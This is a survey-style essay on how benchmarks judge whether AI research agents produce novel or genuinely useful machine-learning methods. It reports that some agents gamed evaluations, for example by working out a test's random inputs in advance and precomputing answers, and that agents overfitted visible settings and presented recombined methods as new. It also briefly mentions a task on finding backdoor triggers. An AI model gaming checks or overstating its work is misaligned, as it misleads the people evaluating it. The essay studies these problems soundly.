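The researchers ran seven models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0) on 36 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers reviewed its best solution to each task, for a total of 252 solutions. For each solution, Claude Opus 4.8 received the task description, the code changes, the history of saved versions and the agent's journal, and had to place the solution in one of eight categories.

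| Category | What belongs in it | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Only constants change | Settings for teaching an image generator a drawing style |
| Training signal or data | What the model learns from, or how training scores it | Partial credit for nearly correct answers |
| Structural swap | One textbook algorithm replaces a naive one | An index for a text search program |
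| Stacking | Several known techniques on top of each other | The same index plus about a dozen small speed-ups |
| Search and hard-code | A search finds an answer, which the agent writes into the code | A list of bits to flip in a neural network |
| Evaluation hacking | The code gets round the intended computation | Working out the test inputs in advance |
| Novel approach | The core idea is outside the task's standard repertoire | None, on purpose |
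| Other | Incomplete or unclassifiable | None |

The judge must ask whether a competent practitioner would recognise the core idea as a known technique. Four things can make a solution a candidate for novelty: a technique from a field where nobody would normally look, a reformulation of the problem, a custom algorithm or data structure, or an insight into the problem's structure that the standard technique would not reveal. A solution does not qualify by being elegant or deep, or by combining many known improvements. If in doubt, the judge must choose an ordinary category, because Li and colleagues consider it worse to call standard work novel than to miss something new.

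The partial-credit example shows how much this view differs from the previous one. Chi and colleagues would put the change in reward on the learning side, because it changes what the model learns from. Under the rubric, it earns no credit for novelty, because people working on that task already design rewards that way.

In the results, also from August 2026, stacking accounts for 111 of the 252 solutions (44.0%) and is the most common category for every model. The researchers checked by hand every solution that the judge had called novel and kept the label for only three (1.2%). Another 16 (6.3%) exploit the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. In one case in the rubric, the task was to compare a million pairs of strings as fast as possible. The agent worked out how the test program generated its random strings, computed all the answers during the warm-up and looked them up once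 timing began. This approach is unusual, so a measure of novelty has to exclude cheating explicitly.

These figures are less informative about model training than they seem. Only 7 of the 36 tasks, and so 49 of the 252 solutions, are about developing models. Of the other tasks, 15 are about speeding up ordinary software, 10 are puzzles, and 4 involve GPU code. Selecting the best of three attempts also removes any new idea that scored worse than a standard one, as new ideas often do. People checked only the solutions that the judge had labeled novel, so they would have missed any new idea it had labeled as stacking. When novelty is this rare, a few such mistakes would change the result a great deal.

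### The three novel solutions

GLM-5.2 designed a comparator, a logic circuit that compares two numbers, which uses no spare bits for intermediate results. The design combines Fredkin gates, which swap two bits when a third is 1, with algebraic normal form, a standard way of writing logical functions. The gates first split the values and later restore them.

Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. Its solution estimates how each part of the picture is moving (the optical flow), shifts the previous frame accordingly, and then corrects the remaining error. The judge and the reviewers considered this outside the standard methods for the task. The idea itself is not new, since video compression has long worked by shifting parts of the previous frame and storing the difference.

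LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in its stored weights. The usual attack uses gradients to find sensitive bits, but LongCat-2.0 instead examined the architecture and found a few bits in a batch normalisation layer that act as a chokepoint for the whole network.

Li and colleagues say that none of the three introduces a new basic technique. Each uses familiar components in a way that the task doesn't suggest. The LongCat-2.0 case is also flawed as evidence, because the rubric illustrates "problem reformulation" with almost the same idea, a bit-flip attack that becomes an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse. The researchers left out a full worked example of novelty so that the judge would not look for copies of it, but this phrase gives the judge much the same hint.

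Only the video solution is close to work that improves a learning method. None of the three solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best overall scores, but three cases are too few to show how inventiveness relates to performance.

### When novelty comes with failure

The same scarcity appears in hardware design. In *ArchEval v0.5*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to design parts of computer chips, such as the rule that decides what to remove from a full cache (a small, fast memory). Their July 2026 results cover 72 submissions from the tasks that involve writing code. Only one went beyond tuning and combining up to three known designs, which a submission had to do to count as novel.

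It was a cache rule by GPT-5.5. The standard rule removes whatever the processor has gone longest without using. The agent's rule gives each item a random-looking number computed from the memory addresses and the current instruction, adjusts it for neighbouring addresses and busy parts of the cache, and removes the item with the highest number. It ran at 0.91 times the speed of the standard rule, because it ignores the information about recent use that makes the standard rule work. Removing items at random is a textbook method, so a stricter judge might not have counted even this one.

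The count of one is also unreliable for other reasons. Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models under test, assigned the novelty labels. Each agent attempted each task only once in each of three settings. At least two of the 72 submissions were exact copies of the starting code, which reflects an agent's effort more than its imagination.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, give each solution a novelty score instead of a yes or no. For a solution s, the two quantities are

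G(s) = V(s) − V*

N(s) = C(s) · (the smallest D(s, h) for any known solution h)

G is the gain, V is performance and V* is the best known performance. C is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise. D is the dissimilarity between two solutions. To measure D, a coding agent summarises the strategy of each solution, and GPT-5 then compares the two summaries on six aspects, with 0 to 4 points for each. The researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

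Like the design-space distance, N measures the gap to the nearest known solution, but the judge can give more points for a bigger difference. Agent C's invented loss could therefore outscore agent D's reshuffle. But the score depends on GPT-5's opinion. Yang and colleagues criticise it for this reason and built their modules so that others could check where two methods differ.

In December 2025 Zhang and colleagues reported results for three agent programs running DeepSeek-v3.1 on ten tasks. None beat the best human result on any task. The highest novelty score, 83.33 (20 of 24 possible points), went to a solution that scored 0.09 on a task where the best human entry scored 99.76. The solution counted as valid because it ran and produced output in the right format, so it was eligible for full novelty credit. The closest any agent came to a human record was on packing circles into a square,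 where it scored 2.627 against 2.635, with a novelty score of only 25. In a separate test on circle packing, novelty rose and the performance gain fell when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random.

A broken method is often very far from every working one, so distance alone cannot identify an advance. Zhang and colleagues accept this and call a method a breakthrough only when gain and novelty are both high. They use the term "conceptual innovation" for a very different method that only matches the best known result, and they count a new but much worse method as unsuccessful exploration.

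### Whether recombination counts

The claim that agents only recombine known options depends partly on how the researchers defined the human design spaces. Yang and colleagues report that 96.8% of agent methods fall inside these spaces, but that includes methods with options no human had used, because the researchers add such options to the space. These new options make up 4.7% of all choices in the methods inside the spaces. If a typical method had eight modules (a made-up figure), that would still mean about three new options for every eight methods.

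In the best methods from the ten configurations that reached the human record, new options make up 12.0% of the choices, more than twice the overall share. Most of these methods come from the emotion task, so the difference may be specific to that task. Still, the evidence does not show that success comes only from recombining known options.

The measured distance also depends on how much each module covers. An agent that invents an entirely new kind of loss moves one step if "loss" is a single module, but might move four if the researchers split the loss into four modules. The collection of human methods also affects the result, since adding another human paper can reduce an agent's distance from the nearest human method but never increase it.

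A more basic objection is that many respected human advances are recombinations. Adam, one of Chi and colleagues' four examples of lasting methods, combines two earlier techniques. Optimizers with momentum averaged the gradients, and an optimizer called RMSProp averaged their squares. Adam does both and adds a correction for the first few steps. In a design space with one module for each average, Adam would be very close to these earlier optimizers. Wang and colleagues concede that computer architecture often progresses in this way, and they treat originality as information about how an agent works rather than as the final measure.

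A defender of the distance view can reply that people also sometimes add new parts, and that agents do so less often. This may be true, but the design-space results cannot show it. Yang and colleagues have coordinates for their human methods and could measure how far each one was from everything published before it. They do not report this distance, so nobody can say whether 73.7% within one module is low, normal or high for a researcher. Papers that adjust one component of an existing system are common in machine learning, and a typical human method might well be no further from earlier work.

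The best available comparison with people covers ideas rather than working code. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (May 2026), Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas with five agent frameworks and five language models. They reported that the ideas stay much closer to the literature the agents started from than later human papers on the same subjects do, and that they cluster more tightly than human papers in the same area. This supports the claim that agents are less adventurous than people, but the study compares raw proposals with finished papers, which may have changed direction over months of development.

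*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that if many researchers rely on the same models, each idea might look new by itself while the range of ideas in the field shrinks. A score for a single submission cannot reveal this clustering, which is a separate problem from low novelty. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers carried out ideas from start to finish, and those rated highly novel as proposals did not hold up. This is another reason to rate a method's novelty after someone has built and run it.

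On this evidence, a small distance is more informative than a large one. A method with the same coordinate as a published one is very probably not a new algorithm, whatever part of the code the agent changed, and nearly half the agents' methods matched a published one in this way. A large distance may indicate an invention, an odd mixture or a bug. Recombinations fall in between, and it seems that only some of them should count as new algorithms. Excluding them all would exclude Adam, while counting them all would include combinations of ten familiar tricks that an engineer would try anyway.

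### A new way to multiply matrices

In October 2026, an AI system produced an algorithmic result that is hard to dismiss as a combination of familiar techniques. The result is about multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to split each matrix into four blocks and multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this inside every block makes the work grow only as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. The exponent ω is the lowest power that any method can approach. By 2026, decades of work had lowered the best upper bound on ω to about 2.371.

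On 2 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof established that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. Explicit algorithms appeared before the end of the month in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026). Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that several mathematicians soon reproduced and extended OpenAI's proof, and that in November OpenAI followed with a proof that no algorithm can do better.

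The central trick is about polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). Pass forms c mixtures,

E_j = P_j − z·P_(j+1)

multiplies each by A, shifts the j-th result by j − 1 places and adds them all up. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

A·P₁ − z^c · A·P_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so one can read off A·P₁ and then work out the others one at a time. That gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, but the mixtures are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the saving. Part of one more product fits into the gap between the two remaining products. This gives c + 2 results for c multiplications, and the extra result produces a net saving. Pass generalised this step from one in OpenAI's proof that gets three products from one multiplication.

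After many repetitions, the method gives any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. For c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

Whether this is recombination again depends on how the design space is divided. OpenAI's proof relies on a theory that Strassen published in 1988, and Pass uses a technique from 1980 to remove a symbolic variable at the end. Earlier records came from successive refinements of the laser method, while OpenAI's proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials. If the design space has one module each for the starting identity, amplifying the saving, and turning it into an exponent, the proof might differ from human work in only one or two modules. Pass nonetheless calls it a breakthrough, which is understandable because the latest refinement of the laser method had lowered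 the bound only from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

The result disproves any claim that AI systems can only repeat what people have published. It does not contradict the August figures, which describe what particular agents usually did with a day and one GPU. One famous success is not enough to estimate a success rate, which also depends on how many attempts at other problems failed.

The task also differs from improving a training script. A proof holds for matrices of every size and can be checked step by step, partly by computer, whereas a training result is a noisy measurement on one model and one dataset, and the gain may disappear on a larger model. An agent working on a proof also doesn't have to wait hours for each experiment. Matrix multiplication has a single record, the exponent, which researchers have tried to lower for more than fifty years. Experts had already used known ideas to make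 gains in the fourth decimal place, so a fall from 2.371 to 2.25 is strong evidence of a new idea. A large gain in model training may instead come from a longer run or a better learning rate.

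## The view that an attributable and transferable gain decides

An evaluator who wants equally clear evidence from model training can try to rule out in advance that a gain came from a longer run or a better learning rate. The evaluator lets the agent edit only one part of the training code, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the result with the best methods people have devised for that part. On this view, a method is an advance if it beats those methods and keeps its lead on other data or models, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the idea is new.

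### Why measure the gain

One argument for this view is that a novelty label depends on what the person reading the code happens to know, since that person decides whether a practitioner would recognise the idea. A design space makes the decision more explicit, but adding one paper to the collection can change the label from invention to copy. Performance measurements are noisy too, but anyone with the code and the hardware can repeat them and average out the noise, whereas repeating a judgement about novelty does not make it more accurate.

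*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which an evaluator who measures distance from known methods would prefer a different design from one who measures performance. Five agents had to design a normalisation layer for a program that learns to control simulated robots by predicting the effects of its actions. Expert readers found GPT-5.4's layer the most structurally different, but it brought no consistent gain. Qwen 3.6 Plus blended two standard layers and added some learned weights, which the experts did not consider very novel, but its layer gave the cleanest improvement of the five, on making a simulated cheetah run. Under the view in this section, a gain on the cheetah alone would still not be enough, because the method also has to work elsewhere.

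### Seven competitions and their winners

MLRC-BENCH, an earlier attempt to score methods by their gain, uses seven competitions from machine learning conferences. Zhang and colleagues looked for problems that nobody could solve with exhaustive tuning or a standard algorithm. The tasks include merging language models, making an image model forget some of its training data, and predicting rainfall from satellite data.

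A competition supplies two reference points, the organisers' baseline and the winning entry. If their results are s_b and s_h and the agent's result is s, the agent's score is

100 · (s − s_b) / (s_h − s_b)

On the forgetting task, the baseline scored 0.0609 and the winner scored 0.0985. An agent that reached 0.0650 would have closed about 11% of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues gave each of five models eight attempts per task and kept the best. The leading model, gemini-exp-1206, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −5.2, mainly because it scored −94.7 on the forgetting task, where it treated removing some knowledge and keeping the rest as separate goals.

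The 9.3% depends heavily on rainfall prediction, where gemini-exp-1206 scored 43.1, compared with an average of 3.7 on the other six tasks. GPT-4o scored higher on rainfall, with 47.5, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because similar solutions are easy to find online. On another task, finding the hidden trigger phrases in a sabotaged language model, the organisers' baseline did little better than random guessing. A gain in MLRC-BENCH can therefore come from a familiar method or a weak baseline.

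Other benchmarks that score gains also get most of their total from a few tasks. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) covers 48 tasks based on published research code, and the five tasks with the largest gains account for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, depending on the model and the agent program. In six of the eight combinations of model and agent program tested, the median task showed no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a language model could recognise the better solutions by reading them. OpenAI's o1 rated each solution from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including innovativeness. The Spearman correlation between its innovativeness ratings and measured performance was −0.06, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), where unrelated rankings score about 0.

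The result is a good reason not to substitute such ratings for experiments, but it does not show that o1 misjudged novelty. New ideas often fail, so even perfect novelty ratings might not predict performance. On several tasks, nearly all the agents also finished close to the baseline, so there was little difference in performance to predict.

After the benchmark appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, added its own version of Zhang and colleagues' tasks. According to the implementer's notes, agents often run out of steps before they have a working method of their own. The program then scores whichever method the agent tested last, which is often the supplied baseline. A score near zero can therefore mean that the agent never tested an idea of its own.

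The rainfall data was unavailable when the implementer tried to download it, so the new runs omitted the task that had produced most of the gain. On the other six tasks, GPT-4o averaged −1.1 in the new runs, compared with −1.6 in the original ones.

### One component, with everything else fixed

MLS-Bench, from May 2026, compares the agent with much stronger methods and lets it change much less. It has 140 tasks in 12 domains, including language models (18 tasks), reinforcement learning (13), robotics (12) and time series (10). Each task concerns one component of a machine learning system, such as the loss for training a language model, and the agent may edit only the lines that implement it. Settings that all methods share, such as batch size and the number of passes through the data, stay within protected ranges. If the component is part of the model, the evaluator counts the weights and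 rejects submissions with too many.

Deciding which lines to open is difficult because the agent can find shortcuts if the region is too wide, and a good method may not fit if it is too narrow. Lyu and colleagues start from at least three human methods per task, including the strongest they could reproduce, and make the region just wide enough to fit all of them. They then rewrite each method inside the region and check that it reaches its published performance, revising the task if it does not. When they have to shrink a task to save compute, the smaller version must still rank the human methods in the published order. Running all 140 tasks takes 705 hours on an H100, an Nvidia GPU.

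An agent could not submit the invented patch from the first section here, because the patch's optimizer, loss term and normalisation step belong to three different tasks, and none of those tasks allows its larger batch. Muon and z-loss are among the human baselines that the agent has to beat, so copying them would give it no advantage.

The agent receives the complete code and the results of the human methods. It can take 20 actions, at most three of them tests, and has no web access. At the end, it chooses one of its test results to submit. The instructions call for a novel algorithm and rule out hyperparameter tuning and cosmetic changes to a baseline, but the score depends only on performance.

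### What the agent can still tune

One of the tasks covers adversarial training. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by teaching the classifier to correctly label attacked versions of its training images.

The agent starts with code for ordinary training and may rewrite the attack and the loss. In one of the human methods, called PGD-AT, the attack proceeds in small steps. If x is the image and L the loss, each step is

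x ← x + α · sign(∂L/∂x)

after which the program limits every pixel to a distance of ε from its original value. This resembles the update rule for training, except that it changes the image instead of the weights and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

| Change | Can the agent make it? |
|---|---|
| A different learning rate or schedule | No |
| A different optimizer | No |
| A larger network | No |
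| Weaker attacks in the final test | No |
| Different weights for the terms of the loss | Yes |
| More attack steps, or larger ones, during training | Yes |
| Multiplying the whole loss by a constant | Yes |

The last change can partly undo the first restriction. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Adam largely cancels this effect because it divides by the size of recent gradients, so how much the loophole matters depends on which optimizer the task requires.

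The submissions contain many numbers that someone could tune. Qwen 3.6 Plus used the loss

L = CE_clean + w · CE_adv + 6w · KL

where CE_clean is the usual loss on the original image, CE_adv is the loss on the attacked image, and KL measures how much the classifier's two predictions differ. The weight w is larger when the classifier is less confident on the attacked image. The constant 6 is a setting of the method. If an agent tried 5, 6 and 7 and kept the best, any resulting gain would count as a gain from the method. The restricted scope therefore excludes tuning of the training procedure that all methods share, but it leaves tuning within the method possible.

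How much tuning remains depends on the task. One task is to train a language model that still works after its weights are rounded to a few bits each. Its editable region includes the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size, so an agent might gain simply by training for longer.

In a task about generating robot actions, the agent is supposed to change only the name of a standard solver and the number of steps it takes. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried several settings and submitted a solver with three steps. The expert readers called this a hyperparameter sweep and said that such a narrow editable region encourages only that kind of work. Under Si and colleagues' rule, any solution to that task that changes only the permitted lines would count as tuning.

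### How the score works

The tasks use many different measures, so Lyu and colleagues put every result on a scale where the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. If a perfect result exists, such as 100% accuracy, it gets 1. Let u be the fraction of the distance from the worst human method to a perfect result that the agent has covered, and r the fraction that the best human method has covered. The score is

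s = u^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log r

Suppose the human methods reach between 40% and 60% accuracy and the agent reaches 70%. Then u = 30/60 = 0.5 and r = 20/60 = 0.33, which gives γ = 0.63 and a score of 0.65.

Some measures, such as the reward in a reinforcement learning task, have no upper limit. For these, let v be the agent's lead over the worst human method divided by the best human method's lead over it. The formula is equivalent to

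s = 2 / (1 + 3^(−v)) − 1

which gives 0.5 when v = 1 and approaches 1 as v grows.

Each task has several settings, such as different datasets or networks, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores for the settings. With scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, an ordinary average would be 0.42, but the geometric mean is

(0.6 · 0.6 · 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.26

so a method can't make up for failing in one place by doing well in another. Qwen's adversarial training method shows why this matters. It was the best of the five agents' methods on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the worst on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits.

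### What the agents scored

The table gives the averages over the 12 domains, multiplied by 100. The human figure is below 50 because different human methods do best in different settings, so no single method scores 0.5 in all of them.

| Method | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
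| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human method | | 42.6 |

Every model improved between its first test and its final submission, but none reached the human average overall. Models exceeded the human average for a domain in only 6 of 60 cases. Three of these were in optimisation and theory, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 and the best human methods scored 41.3.

Each agent had the code for the best human method and could have scored about 42.6 by returning it unchanged. The results therefore show that the agents' own ideas were usually worse than what they had been given. However, the instructions told them not to copy, and they had three tests in which to beat the best method their field had produced. Lyu and colleagues did not give human researchers the same 20 actions, so nobody knows how well a person would do under these rules.

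The models are also older than those in Chi and colleagues' August results. Lyu and colleagues ran ten more models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a subset of 30 tasks with a single test each. *MLS-Bench* still concludes in its 2026 ICML abstract that agents "remain far from reliably surpassing human-designed methods".

The abstract also says that tuning is easier for agents than inventing methods. The direct evidence comes from four tasks on which Lyu and colleagues compared the usual instructions with instructions to optimise the existing code. The weaker models did better when told to optimise, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way. The claim therefore holds for the weaker models on these tasks but may not hold for the best ones.

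Expert readers found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. For the three lowest-scoring models, an agent's score also rose significantly with the scores of the human methods that its code most resembled.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether more searching helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on six tasks that run quickly, letting it make 16 independent attempts or run up to 16 tests in a row. The best score often rose, but it soon levelled off.

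### Testing whether a gain transfers

Tasks differ greatly in what counts as another setting. The adversarial training task covers three datasets and three kinds of network. Several image generation tasks use one dataset with a small, a medium and a large network. In the language model training tasks, each test is a single training run of a model with 345 million weights, and the settings are different measurements of that model, such as its loss on several collections of text and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Passing such a test shows that a method's gain is not confined to one measure, but not that the method would help with other training data.

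Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others and found that, for most models, the gap in results between that setting and the rest shrank as the agent revised its method. They take this as evidence that the improvements transfer. The evidence is weaker for tasks where the agent could see its results on the unusual setting and adapt to them.

In another experiment, they ran OpenEvolve, a program that breeds and selects versions of the code, and showed it only two of three settings. Separately, they trained a language model on the results of its own attempts, again with one setting hidden. In both cases, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose while scores on the hidden setting fell. The evaluator therefore has to keep part of the transfer test hidden from the agent, because an agent that searches hard enough will fit whatever it can see.

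Noise can also look like a gain. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the leading agents' scores on Zou and colleagues' benchmark differ by little compared with the variation between repeated runs. Choosing the best of several noisy results makes this worse, because the best score probably reflects luck as well as quality. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) makes this point about RE-Bench, another benchmark for research agents, and says evaluators need to measure selected scores again. MLS-Bench averages several runs on its noisier tasks, but an agent submits the result of an earlier test, which is not rerun, so some of this luck may remain.

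### Naming the component without locking the rest

In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) set the research subject but leave the implementation open. Their 20 tasks come from 14 influential papers on language models and cover six subjects, including loss design, reward design and data filtering. For each task, they take the paper's code, delete the part that implements its main new idea, and ask the agent to outperform the paper. One task comes from DAPO, a method for training language models by reinforcement learning. The score is near 0 for the baseline and near 80 for the paper's own solution, which leaves room for a better solution to score higher.

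The agent can edit anything in its workspace, download more data and control several machines. It can also submit up to four times and see its test-set score each time. These conditions are closer to how researchers work, but they make the cause of a gain harder to identify. An agent asked to design a reward might get a high score by training for longer or on better data, and it can use the test scores to choose between attempts. The original paper is also public, so an agent might remember its solution.

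In October 2025, Wu and colleagues reported results for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. The agents showed promise on tasks that depend mainly on writing code, but struggled where small mistakes in the algorithm could ruin the training. They were also impatient and managed their computing resources badly. They needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, compared with the half hour that most MLRC-BENCH tasks allow a solution to run.

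### What a narrow scope leaves out

Critics can fairly say that a restricted scope removes much of the research, because the agent doesn't have to decide where to look. The agents that solved every Sokoban board in AI4AI-Bench did so because they chose to replace the training procedure. MLS-Bench also focuses on well-known problems with strong existing solutions, which are likely to be hard to improve. A good researcher might ignore these problems and improve a component that nobody has examined closely.

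Lyu and colleagues did try giving agents a wider region. They report that the agents did no better and often made irrelevant changes that lowered performance. In another experiment, on five tasks about training language models, they let agents use a fixed amount of computing for tests on models of different sizes instead of the usual three full-sized runs. Only GPT-5.4 improved. These results suggest that the agents of early 2026 could not make good use of more freedom. They don't show that choosing where to look is unimportant, since a more capable agent might benefit from it.

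A narrow scope can also hide changes that work only in combination. MLS-Bench has four separate tasks on reinforcement learning for reasoning, covering how to normalise rewards, how to compare an answer with the others in its group, how to weight and clip the updates, and how to measure the model's drift from its starting point. If a new way of normalising rewards helped only when combined with a different kind of clipping, an agent would not find this in either task.

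The rule for choosing the editable region makes the problem worse, because it allows exactly enough room for methods that people already know. Before DPO, the standard way to train a chatbot on preferences was to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. A benchmark from that time might have let agents edit the reward model's loss or the reinforcement learning update. DPO uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, so it would not have fit in either region.

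One submission to the task on rounding weights may illustrate the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 had the model learn a set of values to round to, but the final evaluation did not use those values and calculated new ones from the weights. The results were poor, and the experts could not tell whether the idea was bad or the evaluation had removed its effect. However, GPT-5.4 could edit some of the rounding code, so it may be partly to blame.

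Supporters of restricted scopes can accept missing some advances in return for learning more about what caused the gains they do find, which is impossible if five things change at once. Because the restrictions exclude some advances, a high score is more informative than a low one. An agent that regularly beat the best human methods in MLS-Bench would have shown that it can improve many components of machine learning systems, while an agent that failed might still make advances that the tasks do not allow.

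Chi and colleagues object that scores on such benchmarks still mix gains in execution with changes to how a model learns. For example, one MLS-Bench task is to write faster GPU code for attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different positions in a text. The output must stay within 0.01 of the correct values, and the score is the speed at three sizes. Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a competent version of a known design with a long list of GPU settings to try. Any gain would be attributable to the code and would carry over between sizes, but it would not change what a model learns.

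Tasks of this sort have little influence on the overall average because only 10 of the 140 are in systems and efficiency. Lyu and colleagues also report each domain separately, so a reader can leave that one out. In the other domains, a score can still combine the effects of a better idea and better constants. In the adversarial training task, for example, the score would not distinguish a useful new term in the loss from a well-chosen constant such as 6.

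## The view that useful improvement matters more than its kind

Someone who pays for training runs may not care whether a gain came from a new loss term or a well-chosen hyperparameter value. If a run produces an equally good model in 10% less time, it costs 10% less either way. On this view, evaluators should check that an improvement is real and measure its size, but they don't need to classify the change that produced it.

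Karpathy is the best-known defender of something like this position. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that when a user asked whether the gains from autoresearch were large enough to notice, he answered, "All we're doing is optimizing performance per compute", and called the gains real and substantial.

### Where human progress came from

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data for how cheap it has become to match GPT-2, which took OpenAI 168 hours to train in 2019. He writes that the gains "come from everywhere".

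One example is his own project, nanochat, a compact codebase for training a small chatbot. Its *Leaderboard* tracks how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise numbers in most of the arithmetic | 4% |
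| 5 February | 2.76 | Batch size doubled | 5% |
| 4 March | 2.02 | Different training text | 27% |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by autoresearch | 11% |

People cut the time by a third before the agent's record, and none of their main changes was a new learning method.

An older contest, the modded-nanogpt speedrun, asks participants to train a 124-million-weight model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In the record table, which Trendshift reproduces, the first improvement cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4 with a tuned learning rate and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding the positions of tokens. The second cut it to 24.9 minutes by introducing Muon, the optimizer in the invented patch. Muon became famous, but the first improvement saved about twice as many minutes. The comparison is limited because the easiest gains are available to the first record in any contest, and this one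 also included a change to the architecture, the rotary embeddings.

OpenAI ran a similar contest, Parameter Golf, in which the weights and training code had to fit into 16 megabytes and training could take at most ten minutes. It drew more than 2,000 submissions, most of them from people who used coding agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* (2026) concludes that "some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing components." In one of its examples, an entrant worked out which earlier improvements mattered and combined them cleanly.

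In ordinary software, hardly anyone would ask for a new algorithm. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template engine. Dozens of small optimisations made it 53% faster. Everyone who uses Liquid benefits, whether or not the individual edits would count as research contributions.

Defenders can also argue that the division is artificial, because a method's results depend on its settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had Claude and Codex agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The tuned baseline needs 3,250 steps, and one of Claude's recipes needs 2,930. That recipe uses modified versions of Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, but it also sets Muon's learning rate to 0.0375 and ends one phase of training at step 2,500. With the old learning rate,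 the new optimizer might have looked like a failure, so there may be no single answer to how much the method contributed on its own.

The history does not show that tuning is enough, though. According to a summary on backlist, *NanoGPT-Bench* gave Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch a research task that people had made progress on over months. The agents spent most of their effort on hyperparameters and achieved only 9.3% of the progress that people had made with a mixture of tuning, engineering and new methods. Parameter Golf's organisers also kept a separate track for experimental entries, where they valued technical interest more than score.

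### What autoresearch changed

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) puts the view into practice. According to its README, the project is divided into three files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and nobody changes it during a run. The agent edits the second, which holds the model, optimizer and training loop. The human edits the third, which contains instructions in ordinary English.

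Keeping the agent to one file makes its changes easy to review. The five-minute limit makes experiments on the same machine comparable, even if one doubles the size of the model. Results from different hardware are not comparable, because the agent looks for the best model that its machine can train in five minutes.

In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Karpathy then let an agent work on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied them to a 24-layer model, which produced the 1.80-hour record in the table. The new recipe needed about 8% less text than the old one, so most of the saving came from learning more per token and only a little from faster code.

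gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* (2026) lists what the agent found. The attention mechanism normalised its inputs but lacked a multiplier to sharpen the result, and the agent added one. It added regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to a part of the model that had none. It also adjusted how far back some layers could look in the text, Adam's averaging constants, the weight decay and the scale of the random starting weights.

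Most of these are settings. The multiplier is harder to classify because it is a single number, but the agent had to write the code for it. Karpathy had worked on this kind of problem for two decades and thought the project was already well tuned, so the list is at least respectable engineering.

### The argument over "autotune"

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good architectures and settings that large laboratories have used for years. Karpathy replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his system uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can consult the internet.

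He had made a similar case on Hacker News in an early March thread. He argued that the notion of a hyperparameter "dissolves" once an agent can rewrite the code, and that an agent doesn't need to sweep through a grid of values because it can look at each result and narrow in on a good setting. But he conceded that many of the changes the agent made by default seemed to be tuning, and that the models felt "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. He attributed the lack of novel research partly to the models' abilities and partly to how people were using them.

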